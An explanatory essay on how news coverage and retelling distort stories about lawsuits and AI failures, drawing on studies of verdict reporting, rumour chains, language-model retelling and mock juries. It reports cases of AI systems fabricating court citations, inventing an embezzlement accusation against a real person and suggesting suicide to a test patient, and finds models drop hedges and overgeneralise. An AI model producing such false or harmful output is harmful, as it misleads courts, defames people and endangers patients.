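| An AI system caused the Minab strike | Important detail in dispute | Officials also blame old intelligence and ignored warnings |
| A medical chatbot suggests that patients kill themselves | Facts left out | The patient was fake and the chatbot was an experiment |
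| An AI threatened in the Guardian to destroy humankind | Facts left out | Human editors had shaped the article |
| An Air Force drone killed its operator | Hypothetical told as an event | Full Fact found no evidence for it |
| Lawyers in New York cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up | True | The judge fined them |
| A large law firm filed a bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors | True | Atherton and McGregor describe it without a hedge |

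Headlines about a medical chatbot test show how an anecdote can lose the fact that the patient was fake. Nabla, a French health company, was testing GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and decided that it was not fit for medical use. Two of the headlines stored in the AI Incident Database mention a "mock" or "fake" patient, but a third, "This bot actually suggests patients to kill themselves", does not. In their note on the Guardian article, the editors call the piece "borderline sensationalism" and say that people had manipulated the AI's text to exaggerate harm.

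The Varghese case comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In the Varghese decision, a federal appeals court had supposedly held that an airline's bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing it, the ruling the passenger needed. The trial judge asked the appeals court's clerk, who found no such case. The lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000. Like the Grazinski verdict, the invented decision was easy to refute because it included names and a court. A judge who had not checked might have relied on a fictional precedent to decide who bears the cost of an injury.

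Chatbots also invent accusations. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, and it said the suit accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the group. The journalist soon realized this was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes and partly because Walters had suffered no loss. The ruling suggests that a developer may not be liable when the only person who reads a false accusation disbelieves it. It doesn't settle what happens when an employer or a newspaper believes the accusation.

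Atherton and McGregor's rules for the AI Incident Database make a similar distinction. An invented citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court or a client relies on it, but usually not when somebody catches it in a private draft. In their example of a well-written title, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors". They tell editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a claim is unresolved, and this title has neither word, which implies that the claim is settled.

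The two true stories might still mislead, as the trousers lawsuit does, if careless filings are a tiny share of the documents lawyers now draft with AI. Neither the courts nor the databases record how many such documents there are, or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Atherton and McGregor see a danger of unnoticed inventions in their own work too, and forbid editors to rely on a citation, quotation or date from an AI tool without opening the source.

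## Counts of what the press reports about lawsuits and AI failures

Ordinary lawsuits are easier to study than court filings with invented citations, because researchers have counted real verdicts and can compare them with the news. MacCoun (2005), in *Media Reporting of Jury Verdicts*, writes that until 1981 nobody had systematically estimated the average jury award in any American jurisdiction. The research institute RAND then built the first database, covering the Chicago area, from newsletters that report local verdicts to lawyers.

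### Five magazines in the 1980s

Bailis and MacCoun (1996), in *Estimating Liability Risks With the Media as Your Guide*, collected 249 articles that Time, Newsweek, Fortune, Forbes and Business Week published between 1980 and 1990. Only 118 of them discussed tort litigation. For these, they recorded the kind of tort, the parties, the injury, whether a judge or a jury decided, who won and how much the plaintiff received. They then compared the results with court statistics.

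The magazines rarely covered ordinary cases. Car accidents made up 60% of tort filings but 2% of the coverage. Product liability made up 4% of filings and 49% of the coverage, and medical malpractice 7% and 25%. The magazines also made disputes seem much more likely to end in a trial than they are. Products accounted for 30% of accidents, so their share of the coverage was closer to their share of accidents than to their share of filings. People hurt by products seldom sue, so the coverage would have given readers a better idea of how often products hurt people than of how often they lead to lawsuits.

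### Valuing a lawsuit from the magazines

Suppose a reader treats the cases in the magazines as a fair sample and wants to estimate what a case is worth at trial. The simplest way is to multiply the chance of winning by the mean award, as in the last column below. The other figures come from MacCoun, and the court figures are for 75 state courts in 1992.

| Basis of the estimate | Plaintiff wins | Median award | Mean award | Average value of a trial |
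|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine articles | 85% | $1,750,000 | $5,861,000 | $4,982,000 |
| State courts, all torts | 50% | $51,000 | $408,000 | $204,000 |
| State courts, product liability | 40% | $260,000 | $727,000 | $291,000 |
| State courts, medical malpractice | 30% | $201,000 | $1,484,000 | $445,000 |

A reader relying on the magazines would expect plaintiffs to win 17 of 20 trials, with a median award of $1.75 million. In court, plaintiffs won half their trials, and the median award was about one thirty-fourth as large. MacCoun's text overstates the gap between the medians as "three orders of magnitude", or a thousandfold, but his own table shows a 34-fold difference.

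Part of the gap exists because the magazines favored the kinds of cases that produce large awards. Their median award is still about seven times the actual median for product liability cases and about nine times the median for malpractice cases. Limiting the comparison to these cases makes the magazines' overstatement of the win rate worse, however, because plaintiffs lose them more often than others. The award figures also rest on few cases. A shorter article by Bailis and MacCoun with the same title counts 146 mentions of specific lawsuits but only 52 trial awards. A single $100 million award among those 52 would add nearly $2 million to the mean, so the median is safer to quote.

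Believing the magazines would lead a company to pay almost any settlement and a plaintiff to refuse a fair one. MacCoun thinks this should worry tort reformers. In theory, if people expect huge awards, more of them would sue and jurors would award more, so the stories that reformers repeat may encourage the lawsuits and large awards they complain about. He offers no data on whether this has happened.

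Real readers may not reason like the one in the example. Bailis and MacCoun acknowledge that direct evidence of an effect needs other kinds of study. The closest evidence MacCoun cites is a finding by Paul Slovic and his colleagues about causes of death. After adjusting for real death rates, they found that people's estimates of risk followed newspaper coverage almost perfectly. People thought, for instance, that fires killed more people than diabetes did. But this match could also arise because editors and readers find the same deaths frightening.

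### Which car verdicts reach the newspapers

Bailis and MacCoun started from articles, so they could not see which trials the press ignored. *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Bower, 1999) started instead from a list of 351 verdicts from 1983 to 1996 in injury cases against car makers. For each plaintiff's win, Garber and Bower searched an average of about 40 newspapers for articles published within a week of the verdict. They searched the same databases for articles on plaintiffs' losses.

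Plaintiffs won 92 of these trials, and at least one newspaper covered 38 of those wins. The car makers won 259, and the researchers found articles on only 9. Since an article about a manufacturer's victory might not name the plaintiff, they repeated the search in local papers without the name for 12 of these verdicts and found no more articles.

Someone who read all of those newspapers would therefore have seen 38 plaintiff wins and 9 losses, a win rate of 81%. The true rate is uncertain because the list came mostly from a newsletter that relied on lawyers to send in results, and car makers' lawyers had more reason to report their wins. Garber and Bower cite Californian figures in which plaintiffs won about 37% of comparable trials.

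The researchers also estimated how likely a given newspaper was to cover a given plaintiff's win. The chance was about 0.5% for an average verdict and 13% if the trial took place in the newspaper's own metropolitan area. With the total award held constant, punitive damages raised the chance from 0.3% to 2.4%, a death in the accident or an earlier recall for a related defect raised it less, and burns and paralysis made no clear difference. A local verdict that involved punitive damages, a death and an earlier recall had a 61.5% chance of coverage.

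Of the 27 front-page articles in the study, 22 were about one case, a 1993 verdict in which a jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages against General Motors over the fuel tanks of its pickup trucks. The authors counted articles and words but did not analyse what the articles said. They also used each award as the jury announced it and stopped searching after a week, so their figures cannot show how often newspapers reported that a judge had later reduced an award.

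### Size, blame and politics

Some scholars took the magazine study as evidence that the press favours business, and MacCoun once leaned towards that view. He later came to think that the size of awards explains most of the pattern. Awards cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, editors choose unusual events, and only a plaintiff's victory can produce an enormous award. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, cites federal data from 2005 in which plaintiffs won $1 million or more in 6.3% of state jury trials. A magazine that covered only those trials would show plaintiffs winning every time, even if its editors had no opinion about lawsuits. The only tiny award MacCoun could remember making news was the $1 a jury gave the United States Football League in an antitrust case.

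Garber and Bower's results suggest that the size of an award does not fully explain whether newspapers cover it. Among awards with the same total, those that included punitive damages were about eight times as likely to appear in a given paper, so editors also seem to look for someone who deserves punishment. This need not reflect a political preference, since an editor who disliked car makers and an editor who disliked juries would both want to print the story.

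The opinions in the magazines did lean against lawsuits. In the 1980s sample, 13% of articles mentioned possible harm to the economy, 10% suggested that Americans sue too much, and only two included anything positive about juries. But in Haltom and McCann's study of newspaper articles about particular cases, 43% of the evaluative remarks favoured plaintiffs and 35% favoured defendants, according to MacCoun. Perhaps writers are harder on lawsuits in general than on individual injured plaintiffs, although the two studies also used different publications and coding rules.

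### National newspapers and the coffee case

For *Distorting the Law* (2004), Haltom and McCann studied nearly two decades of newspaper coverage and interviewed people who helped produce it. A University of Washington announcement of the book gives the main figures. The researchers collected 2,347 stories about lawsuits from five national newspapers and found more than three times as many reports of plaintiffs winning as of defendants winning. That is a reported win rate of at least 75%, close to the magazines' 85%. The number of such stories grew about sevenfold after the mid-1980s, while state filings over products and malpractice grew no faster than the population.

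The researchers also followed the coverage of Stella Liebeck's suit against McDonald's. Almost every story left out facts that had persuaded the jurors, such as how quickly very hot liquid burns through skin, how badly she was hurt and how many complaints the company had already received. Opinion writers and then comedians repeated the incomplete version, and the early errors persisted even after the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of what the jury heard. The researchers interviewed more than two dozen journalists, who explained that reporters seldom had time to attend a trial or read its records, so they relied on interviews with the two sides before and after it.

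The university says that most articles implied Liebeck was driving. Overlawyered replies that very few commentators got this wrong, and accuses Liebeck's defenders of treating a few careless writers as typical. The two claims may conflict less than they seem to, because an article might imply that she was driving without saying so, by putting her in a car with a cup between her knees and not mentioning that the car was parked or that she was the passenger. The number of errors found could change a great deal depending on whether coders count such articles.

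Anyone who counts omissions has to decide which facts a fair story should include. Haltom and McCann's list mostly contains facts that help Liebeck. Overlawyered would add that the cup carried a printed warning and that the industry recommended similar temperatures. The university's summary says the coffee was nearly 45 degrees hotter than normal home brew, which is hard to reconcile with the industry range for home machines that Judge Easterbrook cited. A study that coded both lists would be more persuasive, and would probably still find the stories too short to explain the verdict, but it might find that they left out part of McDonald's defence.

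Haltom and McCann (2021), in *When might claims of "too much litigation" be other than political sloganeering?*, conclude that accurate figures about litigation won over scholars and specialist journalists but seldom changed popular beliefs. The essay is openly hostile to tort reformers, and its conclusion is a judgment of a long debate rather than a measurement. It fits the result of the attempted correction in South Carolina that Galanter described.

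### Local news

National newspapers need lawsuits that will interest distant readers, while local stations can cover a suit because it happened nearby. Kritzer and Drechsel, in *Local news of civil litigation* (2012), found that local coverage therefore gives a rather different picture. Most local reports about lawsuits did not involve torts. Among those that did, a minority concerned product liability or malpractice, and many concerned assaults, abuse, fires or explosions. The few stories that reported a verdict did not strongly favour either side. Most reports gave no dollar figure, but the figures that did appear tended to be large.

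Local television reported the start of lawsuits far more often than their outcomes, and the outcomes it did report were mostly settlements. Kritzer and Drechsel point out that viewers who hear about many suits and few results may suppose that most suits had no merit, when most end in a settlement or a ruling. But viewers also heard about people made ill by contaminated lettuce and dogs harmed by contaminated pet food, which could persuade them that some lawsuits are necessary.

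The authors warn that their sample does not allow formal generalisation, but they note that people seemed to get most of their news from local television and newspapers. If so, studies of national magazines measured a distortion that many people saw only occasionally.

Online news seems closer to the pattern in the magazines. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Online Media Mislead Readers About Jury Awards, Report Says* describes a search of Google News and 25 popular blogs over 80 days, which found more than 50 articles about injury cases. The articles reported six plaintiffs' victories for every defendant's, and the median award was $4.6 million, against a national figure of $24,000. The Center opposes tort reform and has an interest in the result, and the sample is small. But plaintiffs had 86% of the reported victories, almost exactly the proportion in the magazines.

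### Who the stories blame

Unlike counts of wins and awards, McCann and Haltom's (2004) *Framing the Food Fights* records whom news stories hold responsible, in this case in coverage of lawsuits that blamed fast-food companies for obesity. McCann and Haltom found 111 articles in major American newspapers from 2002 and 2003 and marked each passage that assigned responsibility. They counted 315 passages that blamed the eater and 284 that blamed the companies, including 159 that accused the companies of deceiving customers.

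McCann and Haltom conclude that such coverage tilts the moral debate towards the companies, but their figures support this only weakly. The counts were 315 and 284, an imbalance they themselves call minimal. Their count of passages that treat responsibility as shared is more useful for questions of liability. There were only 20, or about 3% of the total. Juries often divide fault, as in the hotel accident, but the newspapers mostly blamed either a greedy customer or a dishonest company. More than half of the articles had 500 words or fewer, which leaves little room to report percentages of fault.

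### News about AI

News stories about obesity have two obvious candidates for blame, while stories about AI failures have a third, the AI system itself, which cannot pay damages. It would therefore be useful to know how often articles describe the system as the one that acted, how often they name a company, and how often they follow up when an investigation ends.

Most of the research summarised in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) is about whether coverage of AI is hopeful or frightening, not how often it reports lawsuits or failures. One study covered three decades of the New York Times and found more optimism than pessimism. Sanguinetti and Palomo compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found more coverage and more negative sentiment afterwards. They also report that news outlets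 often depict AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control. A third study found that the news plays down risks and presents AI as superior to people, which encourages readers to think of it as a person.

These findings conflict on the mood of AI coverage but are closer on agency, because a machine can appear to act by itself whether it is described as marvellous or menacing. For the same reason, an article's sentiment is a poor guide to whom it blames. "AI turns on its makers" and "Company sued over chatbot it failed to test" are both negative headlines, but only the second gives the reader someone to hold responsible. Brauner and colleagues' summary gives no figures for how often articles present AI as acting by itself, identify someone responsible, or report an investigation's findings.

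A good count would have to distinguish between saying that a machine caused harm and saying that it made a judgment. Writing that a robot killed Kenji Urada is fair, since a falling tree can also kill someone, but writing that it identified him as a threat credits it with a judgment it almost certainly never made. A program that looks only for sentences with "robot" or "AI" as the subject would treat these as the same. Researchers would also have to record when they collected each article. Vice changed its drone story three times in less than a day, so two coders who opened the page twelve hours apart could have given different but correct answers about whether it reported a killing.

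Press coverage of AI failures is harder to check against reality than press coverage of lawsuits. Bailis and MacCoun had court statistics that did not depend on the press. AI incident databases draw largely on news reports, so they provide little independent check on coverage. Mengesha and colleagues could show how much the databases miss because OpenAI had published figures on its users' conversations, but few other kinds of AI harm have such a source.

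Lawsuits over AI are a promising exception, because courts record them whether or not newspapers cover them. Researchers could copy Garber and Bower's method by listing every ruling in these cases and then searching for articles about each one. The search would have to cover much more than a week, since Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI went on for about two years before it failed.

Such a study would still measure coverage, not belief. Brauner and colleagues' survey found that 1,110 members of the public expected more risk and less benefit from AI than 119 academic experts did. It compares the two groups' opinions, so it cannot show whether the news caused the difference, and the experts presumably read newspapers too.

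## Experiments on how stories change and spread

Psychologists ask people to retell stories to see how a careful account can become misleading, which counts of published articles cannot show. In this method, called serial reproduction, one person reads a short story, puts it away and writes it out from memory. A second person reads only that version and does the same, and so on down a chain. Unlike someone tracing the Grazinski legend, the researchers always have the original, so they can list its details and check which of them appear in each version.

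The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the method famous in his 1932 book *Remembering*. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale about a man who joins a war party of ghosts and dies the next morning. Bartlett's participants shortened it and removed much of its strangeness. Textbooks often credit him with showing that memory is always unreliable. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that his results do not support so strong a claim, although he sometimes made it himself. He chose folk tales partly because he expected them to change a great deal, and he acknowledged that writing out a story is very different from telling it to listeners. One participant still remembered two names from the tale ten years later.

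Later experiments support a milder conclusion. In *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* (2022), 80 students in chains of five retold Bartlett's tale and the vanishing hitchhiker, a legend about a ghost who accepts a lift home. On average, they kept 24% of the legend's details and 21% of the tale's, so a story that fits people's expectations lasts slightly better. Students who imagined giving a statement to a police officer kept more details than those who imagined telling a friend (25% versus 20%), but the difference had disappeared by the fourth telling.

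Passing a story from person to person may damage it more than one person recalling it repeatedly. In *Bartlett revisited*, people who recalled a word list several times kept as many words each time, while chains of people lost many, though a word list is a poor substitute for a story. In *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information*, Dickinson and Drummond (2025) put 155 young adults, some of them short of sleep, in chains of up to three. Every retelling lost content, and most of the extra loss linked to short sleep came from having a tired person at the first step. The most important omission in the drone story also came at the first step, in Hamilton's own talk.

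### Rumours in the laboratory

During the Second World War, the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman applied the method to rumours. Schramm (1960) reprinted their 1945 paper in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They projected a picture of a busy scene, such as a battle or a subway car, and one person described it in about twenty details to someone who could not see the screen. The listener repeated the description to the next person, and so on through six or seven people. An audience could see the picture throughout and hear how the story departed from it. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers and police officers.

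After five or six tellings, stories had lost about 70% of their details, with the steepest loss at the start. Allport and Postman called this levelling. The remaining details stood out more, which they called sharpening. People repeated an odd word, turned one figure into several, or described a stationary train as moving. They also shifted events into the present. In the researchers' example, a story about a man who bought an overpriced chicken last week becomes a report of what chickens cost now.

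The third change, assimilation, fitted the story to what people expected. A Red Cross truck full of explosives became a truck full of medical supplies. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while he argued with a Black man, and in more than half of the experiments with that picture, the razor ended up in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman thought the cause might be hatred or a stereotype that people repeated without thinking, either of which could lead people to accuse the wrong man.

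The razor result does not show what eyewitnesses do, because the people who moved the razor had never seen the picture. In *Cite unseen*, Treadway and McCloskey (1987) criticized legal psychologists for distorting the study in their writing on eyewitness testimony.

Allport and Postman argued that rumours get shorter and that people exaggerate existing details more than they invent new ones. Hallevy's version of the factory robot story adds a mission and a calculation, which seems to contradict them. But they also noticed that people add an explanation when a story has lost so much detail that it no longer makes sense. One participant who heard a garbled description of the subway scene decided that there must have been an accident, and every later participant repeated this. Hallevy's version leaves out the repair and the switch, and may have gained the robot's motive in the same way.

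The two psychologists listed how their laboratory differed from ordinary life. People spoke more briefly because they had an audience, the instructions asked for accuracy, nobody could ask questions, people retold the story almost as soon as they heard it, and nobody had a personal stake in it. The psychologists thought most of these conditions made their rumours more accurate than real ones, and they concluded that a rumour is never a valid guide to belief.

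Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour outside the laboratory and found no sign that people had distorted it. According to *It happened to a friend of a friend*, rumours are often badly wrong after natural disasters and during ethnic violence, but overwhelmingly accurate in some other settings. Some rumours may stay accurate because people outside the laboratory can hear a story from more than one person. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment in which people passed on information better after learning it once from each of two others than after learning it twice from the same person. This is a reason not to count every outlet that carries a story about an AI failure as a separate source, since a dozen websites may have copied the same conference summary.

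### Emotion, threat and motive

In a chain experiment, people have to repeat whatever the researcher gives them, but elsewhere they choose which stories to pass on. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) tested whether people choose stories partly for the emotion they arouse. They focused on disgust because psychologists already knew in detail what causes disgust.

In the first study, 63 students rated 112 stories, most of them legends chosen for disgusting content, and said how willing they would be to pass each one on. Disgust made no clear difference by itself, but once the researchers controlled for how plausible and useful the stories were, students were more willing to pass on the more disgusting ones. They were also more willing to pass on plausible stories, so they were not indifferent to truth.

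In the second study, 42 students each read 12 legends in a mild, medium or strong version. In one legend, a man with a dead rat in his soda either smells it in time, drinks the soda, or swallows pieces of the rat as well. The strong versions scored about 0.7 points higher than the mild ones on a seven-point scale of willingness to pass them on, and they scored higher for 10 of the 12 legends. The medium versions did no better than the mild ones. Students were more willing to repeat the strong versions even though they found them the least plausible.

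In the third study, the researchers counted how many of ten websites about urban legends carried each of 76 disgusting stories. Each additional disgusting element raised a story's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%. This measure is closer to real behaviour, but it reflects what collectors of legends noticed, which may differ from what people told each other. Heath and colleagues suggest that stories like the one about the woman who "received millions" for spilled coffee may undermine faith in the courts. They did not test such stories, which probably spread because they make people angry, so their figures cannot be applied to stories about lawsuits.

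In a larger experiment, reported in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) put 1,080 people in chains of three and gave each chain one of two versions of a story that differed in a single detail. Versions with a negative or threatening detail survived better than neutral ones, but a disgusting detail made no difference. Acerbi then asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the same stories online. The negative detail helped again, but the threat did not, and people who imagined sharing anonymously were less willing to share the disgusting version. Each result rests on one story, so a different story might have given a different result. If the result on threats holds, a frightening detail about a robot should survive when reporters retell an accident in their own words, but should not make readers more likely to share the story.

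Emotion does not always make retellings less accurate. Stubbersfield had 120 people pass legends along in chains of three, and they recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than less emotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Accurate details of Stella Liebeck's burns might therefore survive retelling well if the first person in the chain includes them.

None of these experiments compared a story about a robot with a motive to one about a robot with a fault. The nearest evidence is about social information, meaning details of how people deal with one another. Live Science's *Why Some Urban Legends Go Viral* reports that people remember legends with social information longer than legends about physical survival. However, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015), in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, found no significant difference in which kind 30 young adults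 chose to read or pass on. A robot that wants someone out of its way gives a story two characters in conflict, whereas a robot with a bad sensor gives it only one, so the memory result suggests that people would remember the story with the motive longer. This inference could easily be tested with two versions of the same accident report.

Expectations about machines could have a similar effect. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a chain experiment in which people were more likely to reproduce details that went against gender stereotypes in the first two retellings, but more likely to reproduce details that fitted them in later ones. Readers who expect robots to rebel might likewise remember at first that a hotel had switched off a safety feature, but forget it later.

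### True and false news online

On social media, people can pass on an exact copy of a story without remembering or even understanding it. The best-known study of how news spreads this way is *The spread of true and false news online*, by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (Science, 2018). They followed about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and sorted the stories into true, false and mixed using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations. False stories travelled faster and reached more people, and users were about 70% more likely to retweet them than true ones. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, which fits Heath and colleagues' account better than Acerbi's.

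Critics object that fact-checkers favour doubtful claims, so even the true stories in the sample were ones that someone had thought worth doubting. An ordinary accurate report of a hotel accident would not have been included. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral anticipated the objection and had students classify a second set of stories that the fact-checkers had not examined, with much the same result. This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not produce the finding. But the second set also consisted of rumours, so the study still compares false rumours with true ones and does not cover most news.

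Other researchers have found that fake news makes up only a small part of what people see and share online. Acerbi calls it a paradox that such appealing stories spread so little. This finding is compatible with the 70% figure, because false rumours can spread further than true ones while most people mostly read ordinary news. The 70% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how much further the claim that a drone killed its operator would spread than a routine report of a drone test.

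### Language models as retellers

People tend to drop doubt from a story when they retell it. Management Issues' *Heard it through the grapevine* reports four experiments by David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Zakary Tormala in which people passed on rumours but not their uncertainty about them. Language models now do some of the retelling. For example, one writes the summaries in the OECD's incident monitor. Recent experiments have tested whether language models drop doubt too.

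Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave a language model an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI. They passed the result on 100 times in each of 100 chains. On average, about 9 of 26 details in the article survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, while hedges such as "likely to increase" typically disappeared after one step. People who read the final texts from the paper's five studies found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

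Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the loss of hedges as "certainty inflation", meaning that a tentative claim becomes a firm one. Their figures only partly support this, because the article's claims disappeared about as quickly as its hedges, and a claim that is no longer there can't mislead readers. In their more informative second study, they wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absurdly confident, and all ten drifted towards the same moderate confidence. A model might therefore make a sensational headline milder and a cautious accident report firmer. The cautious report matters more for liability, because investigators often have to write that a fault "may have" contributed.

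In a third study, the model retold a text that set out three views of data privacy. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived, and the model tended to give a list of considerations instead of describing people who disagreed. If a hotel and a robot's maker blame each other, a retelling could lose the dispute in the same way. The instruction to share only "the important parts" encouraged some of this shortening, and all the studies used a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. None of the studies measured whether the model made a machine sound more like a person.

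Instructions affect how accurately models pass on a message, as they did for Allport and Postman's volunteers. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which a chain of 15 AI agents had passed on a rumour quite faithfully. When they removed an instruction to be accurate, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that errors built up as models translated news articles back and forth, and that stricter prompts and a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced them.

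Asking a language model for accuracy can also make its summaries overgeneralise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, checking for broadened conclusions, such as a result about the patients in one trial becoming a statement about patients in general. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled those odds compared with just asking for a summary. The models varied widely, with Claude models doing best. The newest models were tested in March 2025, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

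Overgeneralizing in a retelling could turn one incident into a trend, since "the robot did not detect the guest" needs only a small change to become "robots do not detect guests". Models may invent less than people do. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that people added more new material than the model did. If that holds for accident reports, people are more likely to add a motive that was not in the original, while models are more likely to drop qualifiers such as "may have".

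### The hotel accident retold

The table uses the invented hotel accident to illustrate how these findings might combine. It starts with a short report, followed by three successive retellings.

| Version | Text | What changed, and the finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | On Saturday a porter robot struck a guest who was kneeling to tie her shoe in a staff corridor at the Lakeview Hotel, and broke her hip. The hotel had switched off the robot's speed limit, and a caterer had overloaded it. Its software may have failed to detect her. The maker's tests had shown that it often missed people close to the floor, but the manual did not say so. | |
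| First retelling | A porter robot at the Lakeview Hotel hit a guest who was kneeling in a corridor and broke her hip. Its software failed to detect her. The hotel had switched off its speed limit, and tests had shown that it could miss people on the floor. | The heaviest loss comes first, as in the chains that Schramm reprinted: the day, the shoe, the caterer and the manual are gone. So is "may have", as Ghafouri and Ferrara would predict. |
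| Second retelling | A robot with no speed limit ran down a guest at the Lakeview Hotel and broke her hip. | One striking detail now dominates (sharpening), without the hotel's decision that explained it. The place name survives. |
| Third retelling | Robots are attacking hotel guests. One at the Lakeview broke a woman's hip because she was in its way. | One past event becomes a present trend, a change that Allport and Postman saw in rumours and Peters and Chin-Yee saw in summaries. A motive fits what people expect of robots and replaces the missing cause. |

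These retellings are invented, though a finding suggested each change. The motive in the last version has the weakest support, since no experiment here tested it. A juror reading the original could consider three businesses and a guest, but the third retelling mentions only the robot, which cannot pay, and the woman who was in its way.

The same findings could also produce a different chain. Acerbi's result on negative details suggests that the company's silence about its tests should have survived. Retellers' interests matter too. When police officers in Allport and Postman's experiments retold a scene that included a policeman, they made him the centre of the story and took his side. A group of injury lawyers might have ended with "A company knew its robot could not see people and sold it anyway", which is just as short and also leaves out the hotel and the caterer.

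## Experiments and surveys on blame, verdicts and support for regulation

Experiments on retelling can explain how the hotel accident might be simplified into a story about a robot that attacks guests, but they don't show how jurors and voters respond to that story. Other researchers study this by giving people different versions of a story and asking them to decide a case, divide the blame or state an opinion. Pollsters ask similar questions of people who may never have heard the story.

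Robbennolt and Studebaker (2003), in *News Media Reporting on Civil Litigation*, reviewed the research on ordinary lawsuits and found that press reports gave a distorted picture of litigation and that people named the news as their main source of information about courts. They thought the distortion probably affected jurors' awards, injured people's decisions about suing and legislators' ideas about reform, but acknowledged that the evidence had many gaps. Experiments with mock jurors can fill one of these gaps by testing how reading the news affects verdicts.

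### A large award in someone else's case

Platania and Crawford (2012), in *Media Exposure, Juror Decision-Making, and the Availability Heuristic*, tested whether the award in one lawsuit affects the award in another. Their 174 participants, half of them students and half other adults, first read a newspaper article. Three versions described a real case against the maker of a medical pump that had destroyed the cartilage in a man's shoulder, and gave the award as $800,000, $4.75 million (the true figure) or $14.25 million. A control group read about drug testing at work. Three days or three weeks later, participants judged a case about a woman whose arm a printing press had crushed. Her medical costs were $34,000. They were told to disregard anything they had learned before the evidence, and 87% said they understood.

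People who had read about the exaggerated $14.25 million award three days earlier gave the woman an average of $1,286,000, while the averages in the other groups ranged from $96,000 to $226,000. Reading about the true award made no clear difference, and neither did reading about the exaggerated one three weeks earlier. The one large result may be fragile, because a few large awards in that group could have produced it. Only 70% of participants found the defendant liable, which left roughly 15 awards in each of the eight groups, and ten awards in the whole study were between $1 million and $5 million.

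If the result is real, it supports MacCoun's suspicion that stories about huge awards encourage more huge awards. But participants who had read about any award also thought less of the woman with the crushed arm, rating her between 3.9 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Reading about an inflated award could therefore make a juror less sympathetic to a plaintiff and still raise the amount the juror has in mind.

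Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. Those who had read about the $14.25 million award three weeks earlier reported more influence from the article than those who had read about it three days earlier, although only the three-day group gave higher awards. Jurors may therefore answer incorrectly, even if they are honest, when a lawyer asks whether a story has affected them.

### Publicity about the parties

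Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002), in *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases*, studied articles about the people in the case itself. In their fictional lawsuit, a woman with ovarian cancer sues a chemical company whose dump has leaked into her neighbourhood's water. The company admits the leak but denies that the chemical causes cancer. Before reading a one-page trial summary, each of 72 students read one of three short articles (24 per article).

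| Article | Details added | Found the company liable | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 46% | $300,000 |
| Against the company | Earlier lawsuits by other women with cancer; reports of pollution and a cover-up | 75% | $500,000 |
| Against the woman | Earlier ovarian problems; she rarely drank tap water; a record of fraud | 25% | $175,000 |

The article against the company raised the share of liability findings by 29 percentage points, which was statistically significant. The article against the woman lowered it by 21 points, just short of significance in so small a group. The awards followed the same order, but only 35 students awarded anything, so the differences could be due to chance.

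A second experiment, with 202 students, used only the neutral article and the one hostile to the company. Of the students, 53% found the company liable after the neutral article and 79% after the hostile one. The hostile article also raised the average award from about $381,000 to $592,000, and with more awards to compare, this difference was significant.

Some of these students also heard a judge's instruction to ignore publicity. The instruction made little difference when it came only after the evidence. When it came both before and after, 55% of students found the company liable, compared with 74% of those who heard no instruction, a difference just short of statistical significance. Bornstein and colleagues found no sign that the drop was larger among students who had read the hostile article. The repeated instruction seems to have made students a little more cautious about blaming the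 company, whether or not they had read the article, without removing the effect of the publicity.

Whether this effect is a bias depends on the detail reported. The woman's earlier ovarian problems would matter to any careful juror because they suggest another cause for her cancer, but her record of fraud has little bearing on it. Courts tell jurors to ignore both, partly because nobody has tested newspaper claims at trial. Even an accurate article can change a verdict, including by what it omits. Platania and Crawford cite research by Feigenson and Bailis, who found that people thought worse of air bags after reading articles that gave only the risks than after reading ones that also gave the benefits.

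Judges may be no better than jurors at disregarding damaging information. Bornstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Landsman and Rakos in which both groups read about a product liability case. Both found the defendant liable more often after seeing damaging information, even when they were told to disregard it.

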